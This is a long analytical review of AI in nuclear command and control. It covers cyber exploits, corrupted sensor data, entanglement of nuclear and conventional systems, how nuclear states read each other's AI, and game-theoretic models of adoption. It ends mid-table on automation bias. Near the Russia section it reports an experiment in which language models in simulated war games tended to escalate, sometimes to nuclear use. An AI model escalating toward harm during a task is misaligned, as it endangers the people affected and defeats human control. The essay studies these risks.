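The game tested a cyber exploit, not AI, so its reassuring result in particular may not apply to AI. Players with a vulnerability had a reason to be cautious because they feared that they could not launch. Corrupted data in AI decision support could instead convince leaders that an attack was under way while their weapons still worked. The game provides little evidence of how leaders would react in that situation.

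The exploit was also unusually powerful. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that it would be unlikely to exist unless a state had a highly centralised command system with few backups. They chose a worst case so that, if even this had no effect, they could conclude that weaker exploits would have none either. It did have an effect, but that does not show that a weaker exploit would embolden leaders as much.

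The game tested how people plan for a known weakness, but not how they react to a surprise. The teams faced no live opponent and made one plan per scenario, so no team discovered an intruder halfway through a crisis, the situation that worries Acton, or watched its own cyberattack fail. This design made the teams easier to compare, and many players did write plans that depended on what Other State did next.

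In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) shifted the main concern from disabled weapons to corrupted data. Schneider argues that nuclear warning once depended on a few satellites, so losing one was serious. Modern systems use many more sensors, and machine learning can help discard false data and fill gaps when some sensors fail. However, the data increasingly pass through a few processing centres, which become valuable targets.

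For example, suppose five sensors report on the same object and an attacker has a 10% chance of corrupting each one, independently of the others. The chance of corrupting at least three is under 1%. But if all five feed a single program that the attacker has a 5% chance of corrupting, the risk of a false picture rises to almost 6%. Using one program to process data from different kinds of sensor could also weaken the American rule that two kinds must agree, because one fault could affect both.

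Schneider predicts that different network designs will create different dangers:

| | A few large centres | Many small centres with several links |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate nuclear and conventional networks** | Deliberate nuclear use, because an attacker can be surer of the effect | Hardest to attack, but expensive and inefficient |
| **Shared networks** | Inadvertent escalation | Accidental nuclear use |

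In Schneider's view, the most likely and most dangerous attacks would alter data rather than shut down a centre. Operators who do not understand how an algorithm reached its answer might stop trusting all its other output if they discovered a small manipulation. If forces were already on high alert, the resulting confusion could lead to accidental use of nuclear weapons.

These predictions come from network theory and have not themselves been tested experimentally. Schneider also notes some evidence against the most alarming version, since people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially when they suspected a cyber weakness. The 2026 article gives good reasons to worry about centralised AI but does not show how often mistrust would lead to escalation.

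### Secret access that may not last

An attacker with access to a rival's command system may feel pressure to use that access soon. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) explain this in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* by comparing cyber operations with nuclear weapons. A state can display its missiles to help deter attack without making them much less destructive. But if it reveals how it has broken into a network, the owner can repair the flaw. Engineers fixed the flaws Stuxnet used within weeks of its discovery, although it had taken years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

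Gartzke and Lindsay call the result a *commitment problem*. A simple bargaining model, with invented numbers, shows how it could lead to war. Two states dispute a territory worth 100. Each expects an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 from the fighting, whoever won. State A would therefore accept any deal that gave it at least 30 (50 − 20), and state B would likewise concede up to 70. Any division that gives A between 30 and 70 is better for both than fighting.

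Now suppose A gains secret access to B's command system. A believes this raises its chance of winning to 90% and cuts its costs to 10, so it will accept nothing below 80. B doesn't know about the access and still offers at most 70, so no deal is possible. A could explain why it expects to win, but B would then repair the system and A would lose its advantage.

The model leaves out most of the damage from a nuclear war, which would far outweigh the value of any territory. With that damage counted, A would choose to fight only if it thought its access had removed nearly all the risk of retaliation. That belief would be hard to justify because nobody can fully test such a weapon, which makes the overconfidence in the wargame more worrying.

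A state with a cyber weapon also faces the "use it or lose it" pressure usually associated with a state that fears losing its missiles. Defenders may find the intruder, or a routine upgrade may close the opening by chance. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) adds that access also decays once fighting starts, because armed forces change their networks and switch to equipment held in reserve for war. An attacker that relies on the faults of a particular AI model might have even less time if engineers retrain the model often.

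The wargame supports this only in part. Use of the exploit rose sharply in the more severe scenario, but many teams saved it for later in the first scenario. Gartzke and Lindsay also suggest that a target that discovers a breach might be willing to compromise, because it has learned that its position is weaker than it thought. They worry more about breaches that the target never notices.

A Cold War case shows how merely learning of such a weapon can alarm a rival. East German intelligence obtained documents about a secret American programme called Canopy Wing, which reportedly aimed to disrupt Soviet command links just before an attack. Gartzke and Lindsay infer that it was meant to support a first strike, because without one, Soviet commanders would have restored their links and prepared to retaliate. The details remain sketchy, but according to Lindsay, Warsaw Pact officials recalled that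 the programme "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines".

Lindsay lists 21 ways cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation, and considers all of them very unlikely. Breaking into a nuclear command system would require years of intelligence work and detailed knowledge of how its operators behave. Lindsay sees the greatest danger when a state with strong cyber forces, such as the United States, faces one with a small arsenal and weak defences, such as North Korea.

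### Systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces

Specialists call the overlap between nuclear and conventional systems *entanglement*. Examples include American communications and early-warning satellites. The early-warning satellites detect long-range nuclear missiles but also help defend against shorter-range conventional ones. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton imagines Russia attacking these satellites so that its conventional missiles can get past defences in Europe. Washington could see this as preparation for a nuclear strike.

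*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) calls this *misinterpreted warning* and describes a second danger, the *damage-limitation window*. If American sensors and communications came under attack, leaders might fear they would soon lose the option of destroying enemy nuclear weapons, and feel pressure to act while they still had it. Acton later added a preface to make clear that an attempt to destroy Russian or Chinese nuclear forces would almost certainly fail, and that the danger is that leaders might not fully understand this.

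The problem is growing for reasons that have little to do with AI. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) points to better conventional and cyber weapons, greater reliance on shared equipment, fewer backups in the American system, and military doctrines that call for attacks on an enemy's command networks. Malicious software used in a cyberattack could also spread from a conventional network to a nuclear one.

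AI could link conventional and nuclear operations more closely. Schneider notes that modern processing centres handle data from many sensors and then pass relevant warnings to nuclear commanders. A rival might attack such a centre because its software helps to find tanks, and in doing so also blind the people watching for missiles. For now, this concern is mainly about the design of future systems, but satellites and radars shared by conventional and nuclear forces already carry the risk.

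### Provocation by a third party

The attacker may not be one of the two states in the crisis. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2021) revives the Cold War term "catalytic war", meaning a war that a third party provokes between two nuclear powers. Strategists at the time feared that a small nuclear state might deliberately provoke a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Johnson argues that AI could make such a war easier to provoke by helping less capable groups interfere with warning systems or spread false information during a crisis.

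In Johnson's main example, from 2016, a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. The incident shows that a senior official can react to a crude fake before checking it. It is weak evidence that such a fake could lead to war, because the Israeli defence ministry soon exposed the story as false.

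Lindsay is more sceptical about deliberate provocation. Terrorists and other non-state groups are unlikely to have the skill to break into nuclear command systems, and a state that tried would need a reason to think it would benefit from a nuclear war. Johnson accepts that less sophisticated groups probably cannot attack warning systems at present, but expects AI to make such attacks easier.

Acton thinks a third party is more likely to cause such a crisis by accident. In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, the United States discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. Officials assumed Iraq was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to spy on American nuclear systems. If Washington found Chinese spyware during a confrontation with Russia, it might have to decide how to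 respond before investigators could tell whose it was.

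## How Russia, China, the United States and other nuclear states interpret the same systems

A government's first suspicion about a rival's AI tends to reflect its fears for its own forces. For example, Chinese scholars worry that American software that merges satellite and radar data will find China's missile launchers, while American analysts worry that the Chinese version will mistake a harmless event for an attack. The engineering is similar, but the two countries have different arsenals, doctrines and memories of past crises.

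Governments rarely discuss a rival's nuclear AI in official texts, so most of the evidence comes from scholars and officers. Much of the English-language material consists of Western analysts' accounts of what those scholars and officers think.

### What the five recognised nuclear states have in common

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) compares their views for the European Leadership Network, a think tank. The network commissioned surveys of Chinese, French, Russian and British writing, and Saltini used public documents for the United States. Experts discussed the results at two workshops. All five states saw AI as useful for warning, intelligence and decision support, and none appeared to accept full automation of nuclear decisions.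 Each also feared that an adversary would adopt advanced AI first.

France and Britain differed in their other worries. France worried less about AI itself than about other nuclear states relying on it too heavily. Britain expected adversaries to use AI in ways it would consider "unethical and unsafe". Both countries depend heavily on submarines that are hard to find, which may be why losing their own missiles was not the main worry for either.

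Saltini also inferred from nuclear doctrine what each state might build. A state that promises never to use nuclear weapons first would want AI mainly for early warning, rapid response and accurate retaliation. A state that might use them first would want early warning and fast decision support. These uses overlap so much that a rival could not infer a state's doctrine from its software. If China bought better warning software, for example, a foreign analyst could not tell whether China meant to retaliate after an attack or to launch before the warheads landed.

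The evidence is also uneven. Saltini found official documents on military uses of AI for four of the five states, but for Russia the comparison relies entirely on experts.

### China: fear for the retaliatory force

In two white papers in 2025, China repeated its promise not to use nuclear weapons first and to keep its forces at the minimum its security requires. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026) notes that the second white paper also called for early warning, rapid response and missiles that can penetrate defences. AI that helps an opponent find missiles or shoot them down threatens the whole strategy of a state that plans only to retaliate.

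The Chinese scholars Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng make this argument themselves in a 2018 report from Tsinghua University, which Saalman summarises. They argued that AI could do harm just by weakening the credibility of retaliation, even if it didn't make a disarming strike possible. They wrote that American work on tracking mobile launchers had increased both Chinese and Russian concern.

More recent Chinese writing is blunter about American motives. Ding and Jiang (2025), in *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, accuse Washington of letting AI spread from conventional to nuclear weapons to keep its military superiority. They warn that this could easily lead to pre-emptive nuclear strikes. Liu and Li (2024), in *The Trend Towards AI in American Military Strategy and Its Effects*, worry less about a first strike but expect AI to weaken nuclear deterrence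 because it spreads easily and its use is hard to trace. Huang (2020), in *Intelligent Weapons*, warned that a state that led in AI would be readier to threaten nuclear use, while a state losing an AI-enabled war would be tempted to use tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons.

The same technology looks more frightening to a state with a small nuclear force than to one with a large force. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each missile, independently of the others. A state with 20 missiles then has a 12% chance of losing them all, while a state with 300 has almost no chance of losing them all. If missile defences stop 80% of the survivors, the chance that no missile gets through rises to 67% for the small force but only about 0.2% for the large one. Chinese strategists who trained when their country's arsenal was small had good reason to fear modest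 improvements in American targeting or defence.

China's arsenal is growing quickly. In 2026 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated it at about 620 warheads and reported that China had loaded hundreds of missiles into three new silo fields, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*. Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, put the American stockpile at about 3,700 and the Russian at about 4,300. A larger force should make China less sensitive to small changes in American software. But an attacker knows where the silos are, so China can protect those missiles by launching them before an attack lands, which makes it more dependent on its warning system.

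Chinese experts disagree about how serious the American threat is. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* describes a 2021 commentary in the Chinese military's newspaper which warned that drone swarms could break through air defences and give an attacker "unilaterally assured destruction". Sceptics had argued a year earlier that drones with conventional explosives cannot destroy hardened silos and lack the range to hunt launchers hidden in remote mountains. They also doubted that anyone could deploy enough underwater drones to track submarines across an ocean. Others consider China's submarines a weak point because China has fewer of them than the United States (six against 14) and they perform worse than those of other nuclear powers.

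Some Chinese writers also think AI could calm a crisis. Chen and Zhu argued that better reconnaissance can give leaders more reliable information where nuclear states distrust each other. They thought a state could offset some of the danger by hardening its silos or deceiving the attacker's sensors.

It is unclear how closely China's leaders share these views. A Shanghai research programme funded Ding and Jiang's study of AI in American nuclear forces, which suggests official interest in the subject but not approval of their conclusions. Saalman notes that Chinese academics draw heavily on Western writing about AI and nuclear weapons. A Chinese article that warns about American tracking of mobile launchers may therefore be repeating an American argument rather than providing independent evidence of a Chinese fear.

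### How Americans read China's early-warning plans

American analysts worry most about what China's AI might do in a false alarm, since the Pentagon believes China can now launch on warning. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, argue that China probably lacks a firm rule of dual phenomenology, the American requirement that two different kinds of sensor agree. Chinese military researchers have published designs that use machine learning to merge data from several sensors into one assessment. An officer who sees only that assessment may not be able to tell whether radar and infrared sensors both detected the missile.

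Some Chinese experts see the same design as a safety measure, and expect AI to distinguish real attacks from false alarms and give leaders more time to decide. The American analysts' objection could also apply to the data-fusion software that their own country's Defense Innovation Unit requested in 2026.

Past experience may explain part of the difference. American officers remember false alarms from the Cold War. China was slower to build a warning network, and its engineers have concentrated on not missing an attack. *Fear of False Negatives* (Saalman, 2018) reviewed 904 Chinese technical texts on AI and found that Chinese writers worried mainly about missed attacks, unlike American military analysts, according to Richter and Tom.

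A simple model shows why a vulnerable force encourages this concern. Let p be the probability that a warning is real, F the cost of launching at a false alarm, and M the additional cost of waiting if the attack is real. Launching at once looks better when:

pM > (1 − p)F, which means p > F / (F + M)

Suppose F is 100. A state with submarines safely at sea can still retaliate later, so M might be only 5, and it should launch only if it is more than 95% sure that an attack is real. A state that expects to lose most of its missiles might put M at 50, which lowers the threshold to 67%. These numbers are invented, and no leader is known to decide this way, but the example shows why two governments might want different settings on the same software, and why each might find the other's choice reckless or naive.

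A launch-on-warning posture also makes China's no-first-use promise harder to interpret. Beijing could argue that launching after it detects an attack is still retaliation. But if the warning was false, China would have used nuclear weapons first. Saltini notes that such a posture would also conflict with China's assumed practice of storing warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime.

The evidence that China neglects safeguards is suggestive but weak. Richter and Tom rely mostly on engineering papers by people who do not set the rules for nuclear launch, and on the absence of public discussion about safeguards, which China might well keep secret. They accept that no outsider can judge with high confidence. They also think China is unlikely to have an automated retaliation system. The 2021 commentary in the Chinese military newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a reason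 not to build one.

### Russia: deterrence as active restraint

The usual Russian term for deterrence, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, explains that Western deterrence mainly means threatening a response, while the Russian concept also includes acting beforehand to stop an opponent. Russia's Defence Ministry defines strategic deterrence as a coordinated set of forceful and non-forceful measures that a state may take together or in sequence. In its 2024 nuclear policy, Russia also tries to keep an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation.

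Russian officials describe AI as essential to their country. In 2021, President Vladimir Putin called for AI in decision support systems for commanders at all levels. That year, experts at a Defence Ministry research centre wrote that Russia should "definitely" use AI to support decisions about its strategic nuclear forces, while leaving the final decision to officials. Zatsepina relies on Western scholars for Russia's view of other countries' AI. They report that Russian leaders describe Western military AI as a direct threat to Russian security and to strategic stability.

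Soviet leaders in the 1980s feared decapitation, and Saltini notes that Russian doctrine still treats an attack on nuclear command systems as possible grounds for nuclear use. Software that helps NATO find Russian command posts faster would revive the fear of decapitation, even if NATO used it only with conventional weapons.

Russia also relies on nuclear weapons to make up for weaker conventional forces. Under the doctrine Saltini describes, it could use them in response to conventional aggression that threatened the state's existence. Suppose NATO adopts AI that lets its aircraft destroy twice as many Russian air-defence units in a day. NATO officers may see this only as a more efficient conventional campaign, while their Russian counterparts may fear that nuclear weapons will soon be their only defence. That interpretation follows from Russian doctrine, but Zatsepina quotes no Russian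 official who applies it to a particular American program.

Western analysts also attribute to Russia the idea of *reflexive control*, which means shaping the information an opponent receives so that the opponent chooses what Russia wants. This attribution is separate from what Russian officials have written about AI. Scholars have documented the idea in Russian military writing, but its role in nuclear AI is conjecture. If Russian officers think this way, they may suspect that reassuring American statements about AI are meant to manipulate them.

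The other idea is "escalate to de-escalate", the belief among some Western officials that Russia would use a few nuclear weapons early in a war to end it on favorable terms. The analysts Michael Kofman and Anya Fink, whom Zatsepina cites, dispute a common version of this idea, in which Moscow counts on having more low-yield weapons than Washington. They argue that Russia instead counts on the United States having less at stake in a distant regional war. An American program trained on the wrong version could misjudge what Russian leaders were trying to achieve.

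### Testing the argument in "Waltzing into uncertainty"

Zatsepina's title refers to Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist who thought nuclear weapons made states cautious because leaders could easily calculate what a war would do to them. Zatsepina asks whether more AI would also bring more stability and concludes that, under present conditions, it would not. The argument has four steps:

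1. Russia and Western states mean different things by deterrence.
2. Each builds its own assumptions into its AI, for example through the data used for training.
3. The AI works quickly and its reasoning is hard to inspect, so people may not notice when it misreads an opponent who thinks differently.
4. These misreadings make inadvertent escalation more likely in a crisis, while in peacetime each side sees the other's AI as a threat and hurries to build its own.

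The first step of Zatsepina's argument has good support in Russian doctrine and language. It is less certain that different ideas about deterrence cause states to misread each other. Soviet intelligence interpreted American plans for a long nuclear war as preparation for a surprise attack. This fits Zatsepina's argument, but ordinary fear of a stronger rival could also explain it. Jervis's security dilemma predicts suspicion even between states that understand deterrence the same way.

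A fair test would be to compare pairs of equally hostile states and see whether pairs with different concepts of deterrence misread each other's AI more often. Another would be to show Russian and Western officers the same description of a system and ask them what it was for. Zatsepina does neither, and states that the article is conceptual and makes no claim about AI in use in Russian nuclear command.

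How well the second step holds depends on what the software does. A program that separates missile exhaust from sunlight relies on physics, which is the same in both countries. Doctrine matters more when a program estimates intentions or drafts options. If Russia moved nuclear warheads out of storage during a crisis, a program built on Russian assumptions might label this a warning meant to hold NATO back, while one built on American assumptions might label it preparation for use. The argument is much stronger for intelligence assessment and planning than for missile warning.

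Saltini's workshops offer some evidence on the third step. In two tabletop exercises, experts explored how a crisis might develop if a state believed its adversary had put AI into its nuclear command. The experts tended to trust AI advice that matched what they already believed, which suggests that software could reinforce a national assumption. But many also chose traditional systems over AI, and the AI's built-in assumptions would have mattered less in those cases. The exercises were small and did not test whether players from different countries reacted differently.

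Zatsepina also cites an experiment in which language models playing simulated war games tended to escalate, sometimes as far as using nuclear weapons. The experiment is a reason for caution about such models, but it does not show that models built on different doctrines misunderstand each other.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* offers a partly competing explanation, that psychology and organisational behaviour will shape how people use AI more than the technology will. On this view, two states with the same doctrine could face very different risks if only one trained its officers to question the software. Zatsepina's article is most useful as a warning about programs that interpret an opponent's intentions. It is less helpful in explaining why states fear each other's targeting software, since a government can fear for its missiles however it defines deterrence.

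### The United States: unsafe systems and vulnerable submarines

American officials often suspect first that a rival will control its nuclear AI badly. In ChinaTalk's podcast interview *Nukes and AI*, the former State Department official Chris McGuire recalled American concern that Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone, might cause an accident or escalation. He also argued that Russia automated part of its retaliation because its leaders do not trust their people to carry out a launch order, especially after a decapitation strike. He thought the United States needed automation less because its military was more professional.

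McGuire's explanation is plausible, but it flatters the American side and McGuire offered no evidence for it. Yarynich, the Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, gave a different motive. An American who accepts McGuire's account will see Russian automation as a sign of poor discipline, while one who accepts Yarynich's may see it as an attempt, however risky, to avoid launching too soon.

Americans also worry about losing their technological lead. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American research group, studied 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by military officers, defence engineers and academics. Its report, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, found that these writers saw AI as a unique opportunity to catch up with or overtake the United States militarily, but also described obstacles to using it. Focusing only on their ambition makes the articles seem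 more alarming than they are.

The United States keeps a large part of its nuclear force on submarines, so some Americans fear AI that could find them. McGuire was "profoundly worried" that submarines would become detectable within five to ten years. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, did not think this was close. Saalman cites a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suggesting that the United States consider mobile land-based missiles as insurance. Russia and China already depend on such missiles, so their officers might recognise the reasoning.

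A Chinese analyst could reasonably take Vaddi's remarks as confirmation of the fear that Washington wants AI to hunt Chinese missiles. He said that American strategy includes threatening an adversary's nuclear forces, and imagined a conventional weapon already circling nearby that could quickly destroy a mobile launcher in a forest. He presented this as a way for the United States to need fewer nuclear weapons. He was speaking personally and about the future, so the remarks are not evidence of an existing program.

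Mennesson and Harjani found that neither the American nor the Chinese national AI plan of 2025 discussed AI in nuclear command. They could not tell whether this reflected a lack of attention or deliberate ambiguity. Each government has to guess why the other left the subject out, and one that already suspects its rival will probably assume the rival is hiding something.

### India, Pakistan and North Korea

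India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, except in response to a major biological or chemical attack. Its officials say almost nothing publicly about nuclear AI. Saalman found that a 2022 defence ministry report on military AI did not contain the word "nuclear", and recalls that Indian envoys refused to discuss the subject. Retired officers have called for human oversight and transparency. India worries about Chinese and Pakistani naval vessels in the Indian Ocean, and Saalman warns that the underwater drones used to watch these vessels could collide with one and cause escalation. India might therefore be especially suspicious of AI that could track its few missile submarines, but this is an inference from its situation.

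India has larger conventional forces than Pakistan, which has not ruled out using nuclear weapons first. India's published plans for military AI emphasise drones and border surveillance. Pakistani officers might fear that these tools could find their mobile missiles, or help India win a conventional war before Pakistan could respond. This too is an inference, not a record of how Pakistani officials have interpreted Indian AI.

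North Korea has a small arsenal and unusually strong reasons to fear cyberattacks and strikes on its leaders. According to China Brief, Chinese experts point to American efforts under Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama to sabotage the country's nuclear weapons programme by cyberattack. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. Officers could order that strike under standing instructions, so the law does not show that a machine would do so. It suggests that Pyongyang would see AI that helped an enemy locate its leaders or enter its networks as a threat to the whole regime.

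The table gives the suspicion each state seems most likely to form first about a rival's AI.

| State | Likely first suspicion | Reason | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | AI will help the United States find Chinese missiles and stop any that survive | Historically small force, no first use, fear of missile defence | Good for scholars' views; limited for leaders' |
| Russia | AI will help NATO disable Russian command or win quickly with conventional weapons | Fear of decapitation, weaker conventional forces | Moderate for the underlying fears; weak for specific AI systems |
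| United States | A rival's AI will be unsafe, or will erode the American lead | Experience of false alarms, confidence in its own controls, reliance on submarines | Good for analysts and former officials; their evidence about rivals is thinner |
| Britain and France | Other states will rely on AI too heavily or use it irresponsibly | Small submarine-based forces, emphasis on human control | Moderate; mainly one comparative study |
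| India | AI will help China or Pakistan track its submarines | Few missile submarines, rivals active in the Indian Ocean | Weak; officials avoid the subject |
| Pakistan | AI will help India find its missiles or win a conventional war | Stronger neighbour, no promise against first use | Very weak; inferred from its position |
| North Korea | AI will help an enemy kill its leaders or disable its command | Small arsenal, past cyberattacks, 2022 nuclear law | Moderate for the underlying fear; very weak for AI |

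## How one state's adoption pushes others to adopt AI or change their nuclear posture

A government that suspects the worst of its rival's AI has years of peacetime to respond. It can buy similar software, or it can change its *nuclear posture*: how many weapons it has, where it keeps them, how fast they can launch and who may order their use. Each response guards against one danger but adds another, and the rival may react to it.

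### What a worried state can do

A state may copy a rival's AI because it fears falling behind. If state A's officers can assess a warning in two minutes and state B's need six, B's leaders may want the same software. But B cannot be sure what A's software does. In 1949 American weather aircraft collected radioactive samples from the first Soviet atomic test, and even then some senior officials in Washington doubted the result, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point. B has no comparable way to examine A's software, so it may rush to match a capability A does not have and skip testing its own software. Faster assessment may also deprive B of useful delay. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a roundtable at which one panellist argued that slow responses to a nuclear escalation can calm it, because they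 leave time for diplomacy.

If B fears that A could destroy its missiles, it can build more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A's planners want no more than five of B's missiles to survive an attack. A needs a 95% chance of destroying each missile if B has 100, and a 97.5% chance if B has 200. The larger force makes B safer, but it also gives A a reason to buy better tracking software or more interceptors, which would make B fear for its missiles again.

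Dispersal protects launchers that B already owns. Suppose an attack would destroy every launcher at base and half of those in the field. If B keeps 10 of its 100 launchers in the field, five survive, and if it keeps 40 there, 20 survive. This higher level of alert puts more crews on the road, where they are harder to guard and to reach with orders, and have more accidents. A's analysts may also mistake the first large departure from the bases for preparation to attack.

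Launch on warning appeals to a state that expects few of its missiles to survive an attack, since it requires better sensors but no extra missiles. It adds the danger of launching in response to a false alarm. Suppose B has one serious false alarm every ten years, and each has a 1% chance of leading to a launch. Over 30 years, the chance of a mistaken launch is about 3%. If A adopts the same posture and faces the same risk, the chance that at least one of them launches by mistake rises to almost 6%, and either mistake could destroy both countries.

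A state that fears decapitation can predelegate the authority to retaliate. If each commander has a 30% chance of surviving an attack to order retaliation, giving that authority to ten commanders in separate places instead of one raises the chance that at least one survives from 30% to 97%. But if each has a 0.1% chance per year of using the authority wrongly, the country's yearly risk rises from 0.1% to about 1%. Predelegation therefore strengthens the "always" side of nuclear command but weakens the "never" side. In the 580-player wargame, some teams that knew their command network was vulnerable accepted this tradeoff, and at least one planned automatic retaliation.

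Missile defence may also encourage automation. The Modern War Institute essay raises the possibility that states worried about Golden Dome will see automated retaliation as necessary. Automation would help a state overcome interceptors only by launching more of its missiles before an attack destroyed them, so it would add to the dangers of launch on warning.

AI in conventional forces can create some of the same pressures. Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that leaders who expect to lose a fast conventional war may turn to launch on warning or predelegation to keep a nuclear option. The paper adds that this may not happen, because nuclear war plans already account for conventional defeat and short decision times.

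### A two-state adoption game

A simple game shows when two states, A and B, would both adopt AI even though each would prefer that neither did. Suppose each must decide whether to put AI decision support into its nuclear command before fully testing the software. The numbers are invented, and higher numbers are better. Each pair lists A's result first.

| | B abstains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
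| **A adopts** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B abstains, A gets 4 by adopting and 3 by abstaining. If B adopts, A gets 2 by adopting and 1 by abstaining. A therefore does better by adopting, regardless of what B does, and the same is true for B. Both adopt and get 2, although each would get 3 if both abstained. Trust would not help, since A would adopt even if it were certain that B would abstain.

Now suppose that adopting alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the software's errors cancel out its advantages. If B abstains, A now prefers to abstain as well, because 3 is more than 2. If B adopts, A still prefers to adopt. Mutual restraint and mutual adoption are both stable, in the sense that neither state gains by changing its choice alone. Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will abstain:

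Abstaining gives A: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

Adopting gives A: 2p + 2(1 − p) = 2

Abstaining is at least as good as adopting when p is one half or more. If both states put p at 60%, abstaining is worth 2.2 to each, so both abstain. At 40%, it is worth 1.8, so both adopt. Only the states' beliefs differ between the two cases, since the weapons, software and payoffs are the same.

Those beliefs can be mistaken and lead both states to adopt AI even when neither wants an advantage. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B values adopting alone at 4, it must expect B to adopt at least 60% of the time, so A adopts too. A might also be fairly sure that B is harmless but suspect that B does not think the same of A. A would then expect B to adopt out of fear, and that is enough reason for A to adopt first.

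Vulnerable states need more reassurance that a rival will abstain before they abstain themselves. A state with safe submarines loses little if only its rival adopts AI, so abstaining alone might be worth 1.8 to it instead of 1. It would abstain if it saw at least a 17% chance that its rival would too. For a state that might lose most of its missiles, abstaining alone might be worth −2, and it would need to be at least 80% sure that its rival would abstain.

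Two states that face the choice every year can keep abstaining even when adopting alone is worth 4. Suppose both abstain until one discovers that the other has adopted, after which both adopt for good. A state that cheats gains 1 a year until it is discovered and loses 1 a year afterwards. If each state values next year's results at 90% of this year's, it gains nothing overall by cheating if the other side discovers it within six years. At 80%, the other side has to discover it within three. Restraint therefore depends partly on how long a state can hide a software project.

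The game is a simplification. Real governments adopt AI gradually and for many tasks, and some uses, such as maintenance software, should not alarm rivals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a fuller model of technology races, which combines the security dilemma with features of patent races, such as an advantage for whoever finishes first. That advantage would push the value of adopting alone towards 4. The advantage is less obvious for warning software, because a state that installs a reliable system second still benefits from it.

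### Horowitz's theory: secure forces and accurate beliefs

Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after a first strike, the less reason it has to accept unreliable AI in its nuclear systems in exchange for speed. Horowitz thinks this may be why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear functions, and expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting.

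The second part of the theory concerns how well people judge a technology as it matures. Horowitz describes three stages.

| Stage | Belief about the technology | Main danger in nuclear command |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | It works better than it really does | Officers accept false warnings; leaders rely too much on surveillance |
| Distrust, or the "trust gap" | It works less well than it really does | Officers ignore software that could have exposed a false alarm |
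| Calibration | Roughly accurate | Both errors become less likely |

There is evidence of both overtrust and distrust. Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed events it did not report and followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. As an example of distrust, Horowitz cites Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked well.

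Horowitz expects the greatest risk when a technology is good enough to excite buyers but still has serious faults. If progress is slow, armed forces will not think the software is ready, and if progress is very fast, engineers may fix the faults before anyone relies on the system. A little distrust can be useful, since an officer who doubts a good warning program is more likely to catch its rare mistakes.

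A state's political system may matter too. Autocrats often distrust their own soldiers, so a machine that cannot disobey may appeal to them. However, Horowitz also notes that autocrats may resist automation because they want to keep decisions in their own hands. The theory does not establish which motive is stronger.

Russia is a difficult case because its large arsenal should make it one of the states most confident of retaliating, yet it is developing the uncrewed Poseidon. Horowitz explains this by Russia's perceived weakness in conventional forces. That is plausible, but conventional weakness is a different cause from doubt about a second strike. Without a way to measure a government's confidence separately from its behaviour, analysts could explain almost any decision after the fact. Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence for an empirical test.

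The theory is more worrying when two states interact, because each state's confidence in its own forces depends partly on what it believes about the other's AI. Suppose state B trusts its mobile launchers until state A buys new tracking software. If B then loses confidence, the theory predicts that it will accept riskier AI, even if A's software does not work. Overconfidence in a new technology can therefore do harm both when A trusts its own system too much and when B overrates that system and fears it.

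### Experience with AI and automation bias

The claim that experience improves judgement rests partly on an earlier experiment. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or to an enemy. Each person completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds.

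In most test rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and the researchers randomised whether the advice was right. In the remaining rounds, participants received no advice.

The researchers also scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The table shows the estimated chance that a person changed an answer after advice from AI.

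| Measure of AI background | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
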